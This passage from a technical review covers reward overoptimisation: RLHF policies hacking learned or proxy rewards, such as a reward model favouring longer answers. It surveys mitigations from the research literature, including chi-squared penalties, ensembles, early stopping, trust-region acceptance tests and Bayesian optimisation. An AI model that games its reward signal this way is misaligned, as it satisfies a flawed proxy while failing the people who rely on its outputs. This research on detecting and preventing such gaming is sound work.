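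The resulting guarantee resembles the one for pessimism, without requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy's shortfall relative to any other policy π is at most proportional to

R e^(2R) × √(C(π) log(N/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of candidate reward functions, and the proof assumes that one of them is correct. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C(π). Doing as well as a policy with C(π) = 200 takes 100 times as many comparisons as for one with C(π) = 2. The policy is also never much worse than the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1.

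Ordinary KL-penalised training can need data that covers every policy it might choose, including the bad ones. Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which two outputs are so rare that the n comparisons may include neither. The reward model can then overrate one of them and still fit the data equally well. With a small β, KL-penalised training moves to the overrated output, and with a large β it stays too close to the reference policy. In a more elaborate version of the problem, it fails for every choice of β.

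The best β depends on unknown quantities, and the proof gives no way to find it. A β chosen without knowing them still gives a guarantee, but with C(π) in place of its square root. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score underlies the judges' preferences. If judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues proved that data covering such a policy may be insufficient for any algorithm to find it, even approximately.

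They tested a version of the penalty adapted to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a fixed baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared version | Win rate, ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
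| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The new penalty prevented collapse when training was long or the penalty was weak. With standard settings (β = 0.05 and one pass), the difference was within the noise. In this experiment, the penalty mainly made training less sensitive to badly chosen settings and barely raised the best result.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

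The proofs so far concern reward models fitted to comparisons. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more general condition that also covers hand-written proxies. It requires only that the proxy have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's. Under these definitions, the proxy in the three-answer example counts as very good, but training can still hack it.

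They proved that the proxy reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A short calculation for single outputs shows why such a bound is possible. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Moving to a new policy π can shift the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)(C(π) − 1)), which gives

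gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)(C(π) − 1))) / ρ.

For example, if the correlation is 0.6 and a new policy has C(π) = 1.25, the remainder can add at most 0.4 to the gain in proxy reward. If the proxy has risen by 0.45, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.08. If the proxy has risen by only 0.3, the true reward may have fallen. Developers with weaker proxies therefore have to stay closer to the base policy, and they need an estimate of the correlation to know how close.

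For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. In the traffic task, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true reward was based on total commuting time. In every environment, penalising changes in both situations and actions gave a higher true reward than penalising changes in actions alone. Chi-squared penalties tended to be less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties, and often achieved a higher true reward.

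### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A developer can also stop training as soon as the next step might reduce the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives such a stopping rule from the angle between the proxy and true reward functions, treating each as a direction in the space of possible behaviour.

If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, any step at less than 90° − θ to the proxy must raise the true reward. With θ = 30°, for instance, any step less than 60° from the proxy's direction raises it. Early in training, the policy may be able to move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later it reaches the limits of what any policy can do and has to move along them, which turns it away from the proxy's direction. Training should stop when the angle reaches 90° − θ, because further steps might no longer raise the true reward.

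In the experiments, early stopping always prevented the true reward from falling, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. Because the rule protects against every possible true reward within the angle, it often stops while the actual one is still rising. The developer also needs to know a limit on θ, which without new evaluations has to come from the old data or from assumptions. The researchers had to approximate one step of the algorithm because the exact calculation involves a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of situations.

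### Ensembles and the errors they share

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested a form of pessimism that takes less compute, in which several reward models are trained and trusted less where they disagree. It compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. It used a gold reward model to measure the true reward.

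With best-of-n sampling, the researchers saw no overoptimisation when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. The plain average still led to overoptimisation when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the two pessimistic methods reduced overoptimisation, but they eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single model with three separate output layers reached a gold score similar to that of three full models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025), in a review of later work, cites a comparison in which ensembles that differed only in the last layer resisted reward hacking less well than ensembles whose members each had their own small set of adjustments throughout a shared model.

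*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different random seeds against ensembles whose members were also pretrained with different seeds. Both kinds outperformed a single reward model, and those with different pretraining seeds generalised better. But even these did not eliminate reward hacking, because in some cases all the members made similar errors.

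Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons can easily learn the same false pattern, such as a preference for longer answers. The method of Zhu and colleagues lowers a policy's value wherever the data leaves its reward uncertain, while an ensemble lowers a score only where its members disagree. If every member gave the bad answer in the three-answer example a score of 1, the lowest score would still be 1.

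## Engineering design: checking each step against the real simulation

In the three-answer example, a single new evaluation of the bad answer would have exposed the proxy's error. Engineers who design turbine blades and aircraft parts have long used similar checks. Their evaluation is usually a detailed simulation that can take hours of processor time for one blade, and a search for a good design may need hundreds or thousands of results. They therefore run part of the search on a fast approximation and check it against the real simulation as they go.

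### False optima in evolutionary search

Evolution strategies are a common way to search for designs. In each generation, the algorithm makes random variations of a few parent designs, scores them with a fitness function, and keeps the best as the next parents. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002), following up their 2000 paper, found that if a learned approximation with a false optimum replaces the real fitness function, the search converges to the wrong design.

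They used two standard test functions that take almost no time to compute, so they could always check the true result. The Ackley function has many shallow dips surrounding one deep minimum. The Rosenbrock function has a long curved valley that is easy to enter but hard to follow to its lowest point. With two variables, its formula is

100(x₂ − x₁²)² + (1 − x₁)²,

which is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

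*Approximate Fitness Functions*, a patent by two of the researchers, Jin and Sendhoff (2006), gives the details. They trained a small neural network on 600 points from an earlier evolutionary run on the two-variable Ackley function, because engineers often have only the data left over from previous searches. These points covered the space unevenly, and the network had a false minimum about four units away from the true one. A new search that used the network as its fitness function converged to the false minimum. When they trained a network on 150 points from a run on the Rosenbrock function, its lowest point was where the true value was very high.

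Adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minima from both two-variable problems. When the functions had twelve variables, the researchers added 450 random points to the existing 1,000, but the search still went wrong on both functions, even though the networks fitted their training data well. Random points cannot cover a space this large. Matching the density of 150 points in two dimensions would take 150⁶ points in twelve, or about 11 trillion.

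### Mixing in real evaluations

To fix this, the researchers scored some of the designs in each generation with the real function. Each generation had 12 new designs, and the best 3 became parents. When the researchers chose which designs to score at random, they needed at least 9 of the 12 for the search to converge correctly on the twelve-variable Ackley function. Choosing the designs that the proxy rated highest worked much better. Retraining the network on the new results helped further, and the search then found a good solution with about half of the designs scored by the real function. On the Rosenbrock function, retraining reduced the number needed from 6 to 5. All these figures are averages over 10 runs.

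With retraining, 2 real evaluations per generation were enough to make the reported score of the best Ackley design correct, but not to find a design close to the optimum. A few checks can therefore keep a developer from being misled about how good a result is, even when they are too few to produce a good one.

In another version of the remedy, the algorithm scores some whole generations with the real function and others with the proxy. It works in cycles of a fixed number of generations. At the end of each cycle, it compares the proxy's predictions with the real results. The larger the error, the more generations it scores with the real function in the next cycle. It also retrains the network, giving more weight to the designs that the search is most likely to visit next.

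Jin and Sendhoff tested this on a turbine blade, aiming to reduce the pressure loss while keeping the angle of the outgoing air close to a target. Over 185 generations, the search with the proxy called the airflow simulator 874 times, about as often as 73 generations of ordinary evolution would. The final pressure loss was 0.110, compared with 0.113 for an ordinary run of 73 generations, and the angles were almost identical. The run with the proxy had settled by about generation 120, so they estimated that it saved over 30% of the computation. They describe only one run of each kind, so the small difference in pressure loss may be due to chance.

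The saving is modest because the search cannot safely go long without real evaluations. The patent describes an earlier scheme that evaluated only the best design, once every 50 generations, and was misled on complicated problems. Jin and colleagues say their framework can guarantee correct convergence, but they base this on experiments. In their conference tutorial *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, Jin and Rasheed (2005) still listed a strict theoretical analysis among the things the field needed.

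*A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later applied the same remedy to reinforcement learning, evolving populations of policies for simulated robots. The proxy was a network, already part of the training method, that predicts the future reward of an action. In one version, each generation had a fixed probability of being scored by the proxy, and the algorithm protected the best policy from the last real evaluation so that a wrong score could not eliminate it. In the other, the proxy selected promising candidates and the real environment scored them. On six control tasks, the team improved performance with less interaction with the environment. The team suggests that an inaccurate proxy can even help if its minimum is in the right place and it has fewer misleading dips than the real objective.

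### The trust-region algorithm

Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998) had already proposed a method with a convergence proof, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models in Optimization*. They noted that researchers in structural engineering had mostly analysed whether the search would solve the approximate problem, while they wanted a guarantee about the original problem.

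Let f(x) be the result of the real simulation for design x, where lower is better, and let a(x) be the prediction of the cheap model. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Build a model a that agrees with f at the current design x.
2. Find the step s that makes a(x + s) as low as possible without moving further than a set distance, the trust radius.
3. Run the real simulation once, at x + s.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement: r = (f(x) − f(x + s)) / (f(x) − a(x + s)).
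5. Move to the new design if its real result is better than the old one. Otherwise, stay at x.
6. Widen the radius if r is high and shrink it if r is low.

Typical thresholds for the last step are 0.10 and 0.75. Suppose the current design scores 100 and the model predicts 90 for the new one, a fall of 10. The simulation gives 98, so the actual fall is 2 and r = 0.2. The algorithm accepts the new design because 98 is better than 100. The ratio lies between the thresholds, so the next radius equals the length of the step just taken. The following table shows other possible results for a step that reached the edge of the trust region, assuming that the algorithm doubles the radius after a good prediction and halves it after a bad one.

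| Simulation result | Actual fall | Ratio r | New design | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | 1.5 | Accepted | Doubled |
| 91 | 9 | 0.9 | Accepted | Doubled |
| 98 | 2 | 0.2 | Accepted | Unchanged |
| 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Accepted | Halved |
| 103 | −3 | −0.3 | Rejected | Halved |

In the first row, the model's prediction is wrong by 5, but the algorithm still widens the radius because the result was better than predicted. The test measures how well the model predicts improvement, which matters more here than its general accuracy.

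Some versions accept a step only if the ratio reaches a minimum. With a minimum of 0.25, the algorithm would reject the design that scores 98, even though it is better than the current one, and try again with a smaller radius.

Engineers had previously used "move limits", which also restrict the size of each step, but adjusted them by intuition. Alexandrov and colleagues knew of no convergence proof for algorithms that use them. Similarly, the KL limits in RLHF bound how far the policy moves but include no acceptance test against the true reward.

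The engineer can also use the ratio to choose a model. If the current model has been predicting improvements very well, the engineer can try one that takes less computation. If it has been predicting them badly, switching to a more detailed model may work better than shrinking the radius.

### What the model has to get right

The acceptance test prevents the real result from getting worse, but it does not ensure that the search reaches even a local optimum. In the toy case, where the true optimum is w = 1 but the proxy's minimum is w = 0.8, a search that starts at w = 0 would pass every check and still stop at 0.8.

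Alexandrov and colleagues therefore require the model to match both the value and the gradient of the real objective at the current design:

a(x) = f(x) and ∇a(x) = ∇f(x).

In the toy case, the true loss has a slope of −0.4 at w = 0.8, so the engineer would have to tilt the proxy to match. Adding a straight line with that slope moves the proxy's minimum to w = 1, and the next step reaches the true optimum. One step is enough because the two losses have the same curvature. In general, the engineer has to match the proxy's slope to the true loss again after every accepted step.

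An engineer can make any fast model match the real simulation at the current design by multiplying it by a correction factor. If the real simulation gives 12 there and the fast model gives 10, the factor is 1.2. The engineer also calculates how quickly the factor changes around this design and extrapolates it linearly to nearby designs. The corrected model then has the right value and gradient at the current design, and it keeps whatever the fast model captures about designs further away.

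This requires the gradient of the real simulation, which many simulators cannot provide. Conn, Scheinberg and Vicente introduced a weaker condition, that the model be "fully linear". Bandeira, Scheinberg and Vicente (2013), in *Convergence of trust-region methods based on probabilistic models*, state it as two bounds that must hold everywhere within the trust radius δ:

error in the gradient ≤ κ₁δ

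error in the value ≤ κ₂δ²

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ must stay the same throughout the search, although the algorithm does not need to know them. Halving the radius halves the largest permitted error in the gradient and quarters that in the value. The model can be wrong at every point, including the current design, as long as the errors shrink in this way.

Engineers can build such a model from simulation results alone, by running the simulation at several nearby designs and fitting a simple function to the results. A linear function of n variables has n + 1 coefficients, so fitting one takes n + 1 results. For a turbine blade that Jin and Rasheed describe with 46 parameters, this would take 47 simulations, some of which the engineer might reuse in later steps. A neural network with a billion parameters would need a billion and one evaluations, so developers could not model its true reward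 this way.

The approach can need very few evaluations when there are few variables. On the two-variable Rosenbrock function, Bandeira and colleagues compared a trust-region method that used quadratic models with a search that tried fixed directions in turn. The trust-region method reached a value of 10⁻¹⁴ in 62 evaluations, while the other search took 11,307 to reach 10⁻⁶.

### Why the search reaches a stationary point

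The proof of Bandeira and colleagues assumes that the objective is smooth and bounded below, and that the models' curvature stays bounded. In their version, a step must achieve a minimum ratio, and the algorithm widens the radius only if the model's slope is also steep enough for the current radius. The argument is easiest to follow when every model is fully linear.

The radius must shrink to zero if the real objective has a lower limit. Each time the algorithm widens a radius of δ, the step has lowered the objective by at least a constant times δ². If the radius kept returning to 0.1, for example, the objective would fall by at least the same amount infinitely many times and eventually pass below its limit.

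But the radius cannot shrink to zero while the true gradient stays above some fixed size. Suppose the slope is 1 and κ₂ = 2.5. Within a radius of 0.1, the model predicts a fall of about 0.1. The errors at the two ends of the step total at most 5δ² = 0.05, so the ratio lies between about 0.5 and 1.5. Within a radius of 0.01, the predicted fall is about 0.01 and the errors total at most 0.0005, so the ratio lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Once the radius is small enough, every step passes the test and the algorithm widens the radius. The two conclusions contradict each other unless the true gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero. A longer argument shows that it also stays close to zero.

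When the algorithm shrinks the radius, it has to search for the best step again rather than take a shorter step in the same direction. The path to the model's minimum may curve, so a straight line from the current design to that minimum may not start downhill on the real objective. The best step within a very small radius points almost directly down the model's slope, which is close to the true slope.

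Alexandrov and colleagues call their method "globally convergent", meaning that it converges from any starting design, but the point it reaches may be only a local optimum. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² + 0.3w has two minima, one at about w = 0.96, where the loss is 0.29, and a lower one at about w = −1.04, where the loss is −0.31. A search that starts at w = 2 with a maximum radius of 0.5 will stop at 0.96, even if its model is perfect, because every design within that radius is worse and the test ignores designs further away. More accurate models, which also approximate the curvature of the objective, can rule out some stationary points that are not local optima, but they cannot show which minimum is lowest.

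An engineer can combine this guarantee with a broader search. *A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011) shows how to add surrogates, heuristics or any other search method to a trust-region algorithm while preserving convergence to a stationary point. An evolutionary search could therefore look for a better local optimum while the trust-region steps provide the guarantee. Reliably finding the global optimum requires evaluating designs far from the current one, as methods such as Bayesian optimisation are built to do.

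### Unreliable models and noisy evaluations

A learned proxy may not satisfy the fully linear bounds at every step. Bandeira and colleagues proved that the true gradient still converges to zero with probability 1 if, at each step, the proxy satisfies the bounds with a probability of at least one half, whatever happened in earlier steps.

Their proof treats the radius as a random walk. When the radius is small and the true gradient is not close to zero, a good model always leads to an accepted step, and the algorithm multiplies the radius by a fixed factor. A bad model at worst makes the algorithm divide the radius by the same factor. If the factor is 2 and six of the next ten models are good, the radius grows at least fourfold. When good models are at least as likely as bad ones, the radius cannot shrink to zero, which leads to the same contradiction as before. The algorithm checks the real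 result before it moves, so a bad model can waste a simulation but cannot make the design worse.

The condition is hard to meet with a frozen reward model because its errors at different steps are not independent. If it wrongly rewards length in the region the policy has reached, it will probably do so again at the next step. A developer would have to rebuild or correct the model often enough that, at each step, it has at least an even chance of being accurate, regardless of past failures.

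Bandeira and colleagues also assume that the real evaluation is exact, which is reasonable for many simulations but not for human judgement. Inconsistency like that measured by Dubois and colleagues in human judges would affect the acceptance test. Suppose a new design truly improves the score by 2 points, but each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the new design will appear worse than the old one 39% of the time. Averaging 50 evaluations of each design reduces this to about 2%.

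*Stochastic Optimization Using a Trust-Region Method and Random Models* (Chen, Menickelly and Scheinberg, 2015) extends the theory to this case, with an algorithm that uses estimates instead of exact values both to build the model and to judge each step. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to a stationary point with probability 1 if the models and the estimates are each accurate enough with a sufficiently high, fixed probability, however the developer obtains them. Of the trust-region results, this is the closest to training on human judgements.

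The number of judgements could still be very large. A fully linear model's value error must stay in proportion to δ², so the estimates behind it must become more precise as the radius δ shrinks. The error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of judgements, so the number needed grows as 1/δ⁴. Each time the radius halves, the developer needs 16 times as many judgements per design. The last steps towards a stationary point would therefore need far more judgements than the early improvements, and a developer with a limited budget would probably have to stop before reaching it.

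Chen and colleagues also give examples in which the noise is biased. A constant bias cancels when the algorithm compares two designs. But if all the judges overrate long answers, the search will converge to a stationary point of their average score, which includes that bias.

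## Bayesian optimisation: choosing what to evaluate next

A trust-region search evaluates the true objective only near the current design, so it can miss a better optimum further away. Bayesian optimisation can evaluate a design anywhere, and it uses a proxy to choose which one. The proxy gives a prediction and an estimate of how wrong that prediction may be, and the algorithm balances the two when it picks the next design. Some of these methods provably approach the global optimum if the proxy's assumptions about the true objective hold.

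### Predictions with error bars

The usual proxy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown scores of all designs as jointly normal random variables. A covariance function, or kernel, sets the covariance between the scores of any two designs, which is typically high for similar designs. The standard deviation of each prediction serves as its error bar.

Suppose every prediction starts at 0 with an error bar of 1, and an exact evaluation of one design gives 0.8. If a second design's score has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, its prediction becomes 0.72 with an error bar of 0.44. If the correlation is only 0.1, the prediction becomes 0.08 and the error bar stays close to 1. For any number of evaluations, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the prediction μ(x) and the error bar s(x) as

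μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the results so far and σ² is the variance of the noise in them. K holds the covariances between the evaluated designs, and k(x) holds their covariances with x. The second formula does not contain y, so for a fixed kernel the error bars depend on which designs the developer has evaluated and not on the results. Even a very surprising result does not widen them.

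### How a search can stall

A simple way to use the proxy is to evaluate the design with the highest predicted score, update the proxy and repeat. Srinivas and colleagues warn that this method is too greedy and tends to get stuck in shallow local optima. The method can even stop at a point that is not a local optimum.

Take a design with one setting, x, between 0 and 2, whose true score is

1 + (x − 1) − (x − 1)² − (x − 1)³.

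Evaluations at x = 0, 1 and 2 return 0, 1 and 0. These results are symmetric, so a Gaussian process with a standard kernel predicts the highest score at x = 1. The developer evaluates x = 1 again and gets the same result, so the proxy stays the same. But the true score has a slope of 1 at x = 1 and rises to 1.19 at x = 1.33.

We can use the proxy's error bars to choose where to evaluate next. With a squared-exponential kernel, a common choice, and a length-scale of 0.7, the error bar is zero at x = 1, where the score is already known. At x = 1.33, the prediction is 0.82 with an error bar of 0.27, so the true score there could easily be above 1.

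### Choosing by the upper bound

Srinivas and colleagues analysed a rule called GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. In round t, it evaluates the design with the highest value of

μ(x) + √β_t × s(x),

where √β_t is a multiplier that grows slowly. Suppose the multiplier is 2 and there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Prediction | Error bar | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
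| B | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The rule picks B, although A has the higher predicted score. If B's true score is 0.80, the search has found a better design. If it is 0.60, a precise evaluation lowers B's upper bound to about 0.60, and the rule picks A next.

In the stalled example, the upper bound is highest at about x = 0.67 and x = 1.33, which tie because of the symmetry. The second point is almost exactly the true optimum. If the search tries 0.67 first, it gets a score of 0.59, which is lower than predicted. This breaks the tie, and the search moves to the other side.

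Some methods for training language models also use this optimism, but Zhu and colleagues recommend the opposite, pessimism, when the dataset is fixed. An optimistic search can risk trying uncertain designs because each new evaluation corrects the proxy, which cannot happen when the proxy is frozen.

### Why the average regret goes to zero

When there are finitely many designs and the true scores are a random draw from the Gaussian process, Srinivas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

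regret after T rounds ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T).

C depends only on the noise, and γ_T is the maximum information gain, meaning the most that any T evaluations could reveal about the true scores. The information from a set of evaluations is

½ × the sum of log(1 + s²/σ²),

where s is the error bar of each design just before its evaluation. If the error bar is 1 and the noise variance is 0.025, one evaluation gives 1.86 nats. Evaluating the same design again gives only 0.34 nats, because the error bar has already shrunk.

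The proof has four steps:

1. The multiplier is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every true score stays within √β_t error bars of its prediction in every round.
2. The chosen design has the highest upper bound, so this bound is at least as high as the optimum's true score. The chosen design's own true score cannot be below its lower bound. The shortfall in that round is therefore at most 2√β_t times its error bar.
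3. A large shortfall thus requires a wide error bar, and evaluating a design with a wide error bar gives a lot of information.
4. The total information cannot exceed γ_T, so large shortfalls must become rare. The sum of the squared shortfalls is at most C β_T γ_T, and a standard inequality turns this into the bound on regret.

Dividing by T gives an average regret of at most √(C β_T γ_T / T), which goes to zero if β_T γ_T grows more slowly than T. For the squared-exponential kernel with d variables, γ_T grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1), so the condition holds. The best design evaluated so far is at least as good as the average, so its true score approaches the global optimum. This guarantee is stronger than that of trust-region methods, which ensure only convergence to a stationary point.

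The regret bound may still be uninformative for a search of realistic length. After T = 1,000 rounds, (log T)^(d+1) is about 48 for one variable (d = 1) and 1.7 billion for ten. Noise also slows convergence. *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* (de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi, 2012) summarises the result for noisy evaluations as regret that falls at roughly 1/√t, so halving it takes about four times as many evaluations. The paper proves an almost exponential rate for evaluations without noise, but human judgements are noisy, so the slower rate applies to them.

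Srinivas and colleagues also proved a version for any fixed function that is smooth enough as measured by the kernel. They tested GP-UCB on synthetic functions, temperatures from 46 sensors in a building and traffic speeds from 357 road sensors, and it did at least as well as the established rules. With 1,000 candidate designs and δ = 0.1, the multiplier in the theory is 4.4 in the first round and 6.9 in the thousandth. GP-UCB did better on the synthetic functions when they divided β_t, the square of the multiplier, by 5. This lowers the multiplier to between 2.0 and 3.1, below the values used in the proof.

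### When error bars shrink too fast

Expected improvement, an older and very popular rule, picks the design with the highest average gain over the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best result so far is 0.70, the expected improvement is 0.004 for candidate A and 0.020 for candidate B, so this rule also picks B.

Bull (2011) proved a convergence rate for the rule in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, assuming that evaluations are exact and the developer fixes the Gaussian process's parameters in advance. For functions of smoothness ν (roughly, the number of times they can be differentiated), the shortfall after n evaluations falls at least as fast as n^(−ν/d) if ν is at most 1, apart from logarithmic factors, and as n^(−1/d) if ν is larger. He also proved that no method can converge faster than n^(−ν/d) in the worst case. Even at that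 rate, halving the worst-case shortfall for a turbine blade with 46 parameters and ν = 2.5 would take about 350,000 times as many evaluations.

In practice, developers usually estimate the parameters from the results as they arrive. Bull proved that expected improvement may then never converge, even on smooth functions. His counterexample, restated for a score to be maximised, is a function that is flat at 0 except for a hollow where it drops to −1, and the hollow contains a narrow peak that rises to 1. The search evaluates a few points in the hollow, finds only low scores and eventually stops returning, so with high probability it never finds the peak.

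The cause is the standard estimate of the overall variance, which divides a measure of the function's roughness by the number of evaluations. That measure has an upper limit, so the estimate shrinks towards zero as evaluations accumulate. After 100 evaluations, this division alone has made every error bar ten times narrower, even in unexplored regions. Suppose a point in the hollow has a predicted score 1 below the best result. With an error bar of 0.5, its expected improvement is 0.004. Narrowing the error bar to 0.05 reduces that to below 10⁻⁹⁰, and almost any other point then looks more promising.

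Bull fixes this by leaving out the division by n. The search must also keep spreading out if all the results so far are identical, for instance by choosing the next point at random. The method then converges at the same rates as with fixed parameters, although no single bound holds for all functions. Alternatively, evaluating a random point in a small fraction of rounds gives a nearly optimal rate even with the faulty variance estimate.

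Fixing the parameters in advance is not always enough either. In *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, Yarotsky (2011) used a kernel that assumes extremely smooth functions and started the search at the optimum of such a function, x = 0. The next evaluations were at −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1 and 0.0036, and the tenth was within 10⁻⁴³ of the starting point. If the function had a higher peak between the evaluated points, the search would follow the same path and miss it. Yarotsky notes that a method can be guaranteed to find the optimum of every continuous function only if it eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point. He recommends kernels that allow rougher functions. His proof covers only one variable, and a real search may end before this clustering matters. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) still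 describes clear gaps in the convergence theory for expected improvement.

### When the model is wrong everywhere by a little

Kernels are a developer's guess about the true objective, and the guess is rarely exact. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true function is within a distance ε of some function that the model allows. The usual error bars are then no longer valid, because they take account of noise and missing data but not of the model's own error. Bogunovic and Krause widen them by adding a term proportional to ε√t to the multiplier, and prove that regret grows no faster than

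B√(γ_T T) + γ_T√T + εT√γ_T,

apart from constant factors, where B limits the complexity of the functions that the model allows. The last term grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. They show that regret of order εT is unavoidable in general. A second algorithm achieves nearly the same bound without knowing ε.

A simple case shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose the model allows only flat functions, and the true function is flat apart from one extremely narrow peak 0.05 high. Evaluating designs away from the peak does not reveal where it is. If there are too many designs to try individually, the search loses 0.05 in almost every round.

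If regret were √T + 0.05T, the average per round would be 0.15 after 100 rounds, 0.06 after 10,000 and 0.05 after a million. The search would settle a fixed distance from the optimum, although its early progress would look like convergence. More evaluations cannot close this gap unless the developer also uses a more flexible model.

### Cheap and costly sources

Developers often have several ways to evaluate a design, such as a coarse simulation and a detailed one, or a quick human judgement and a careful one. In multi-fidelity optimisation, the algorithm chooses both which design to evaluate and which method to evaluate it with.

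Suppose an approximation always scores a design within 0.05 of the full evaluation, and the best full evaluation so far is 0.70. If the approximation gives a design 0.60, its true score is at most 0.65, so the algorithm can discard it without a full evaluation. If the approximation gives 0.68, the true score could be as high as 0.73, so a full evaluation may be worthwhile. Discarding designs this way is safe only if the 0.05 limit is correct. If the approximation underrates a design by 0.20, a true score of 0.80 appears as 0.60, and the algorithm discards what may be the best design.

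When people do the evaluating, even the early exploratory rounds can be a burden. Liao, Belo and colleagues (*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, 2026) adapted a virtual-reality keyboard to each user. Standard Bayesian optimisation begins with nearly random layouts, which users have to try and sometimes relearn. The team first trained the optimiser on simulated users, after which it needed significantly fewer rounds with real people. Because real users may differ from simulated ones, the system estimates how unusual each person is and relies more on a standard selection rule when the simulations seem a poor guide.

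### Repairing a proxy while an AI agent searches

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the selection rule also proposes the designs. *Online Surrogate Repair* (Feng, Torr and Andreis, 2026) separates proposing designs from selecting them. An AI agent proposes designs and gets feedback from a proxy in every episode. All its proposals go into an archive. At regular intervals, a selection rule picks one archived design for expensive evaluation, and the result is added to the proxy's data. The proxy is a pretrained model for tabular data, which uses new rows without retraining.

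They first tested selection rules without an agent, on 40 synthetic problems with known answers. Each rule chose 32 designs to evaluate. They then measured the proxy's average prediction error and its maximum regret, which is how far the design the proxy rates highest falls short of the true best. They expressed regret as a share of the problem's typical range of scores. The improvements below are averages over two proxy models and two sizes of starting dataset.

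| Rule for choosing designs | Fall in maximum regret | Fall in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 90th-percentile prediction | 0.424 | −0.0002 |
| Highest expected improvement | 0.409 | 0.0011 |
| Highest predicted score | 0.387 | −0.0017 |
| Widest prediction interval | 0.063 | 0.0046 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.0045 |

The rules that most improved average accuracy reduced regret the least. As in the three-answer example, average error mostly reflects typical designs, while maximum regret depends on the design with the highest proxy score. Choosing the design with the widest interval uses many evaluations on designs that are uncertain but unlikely to be the best. Even the most successful rule only reduced maximum regret from about 0.97 to 0.54, so the designs with the highest proxy scores were still often poor.

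In the main experiment, a language-model agent searched each of 20 new synthetic problems for 200 episodes. Regret is how far the best design confirmed by the expensive evaluation fell short of the optimum.

| Use of costly evaluations | Number | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 0.143 |
| Expected improvement, all before the search | 32 | 0.098 |
| Highest predicted score, during the search | 32 | 0.098 |
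| Expected improvement, during the search | 32 | 0.055 |
| The agent's own choice, every episode | 200 | 0.076 |
| Expected improvement, every episode | 200 | 0.028 |

Spreading the same 32 evaluations over the search cut regret by 44% compared with using them all beforehand. The spread-out evaluations also gave lower average regret than 200 evaluations of the agent's own choices, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.030 to 0.084 against 0.047 to 0.107). Doubling the budget to 64 lowered regret only to 0.048. When the evaluations had random noise, repair during the search still gave lower regret than repair beforehand (0.091 against 0.112).

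Choosing the highest predicted score did much worse here than expected improvement. Its successive evaluations were 0.08 times as far apart as the average distance between designs in the starting data, compared with 0.36 times for expected improvement. A rule that aimed for broad coverage spaced them 0.92 times as far apart and did even worse, with a regret of 0.117.

Feng and colleagues also tried the method on a search for stable crystals in 30 chemical systems. With 32 expensive evaluations spread over 300 episodes, a single agent made an average of 53.9 discoveries, compared with 65.4 when every episode received an expensive evaluation. Evaluating every episode took at least seven times as many evaluations to match the method's result. But the team counted discoveries by checking all the proposals afterwards, and did not include those checks in the budget. A laboratory would have to run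 them to find out which proposals were real discoveries. On a measure that used only evaluations made during the search, the best crystal after 32 evaluations scored 126 with repair and 114 without the longer search that the proxy made possible.

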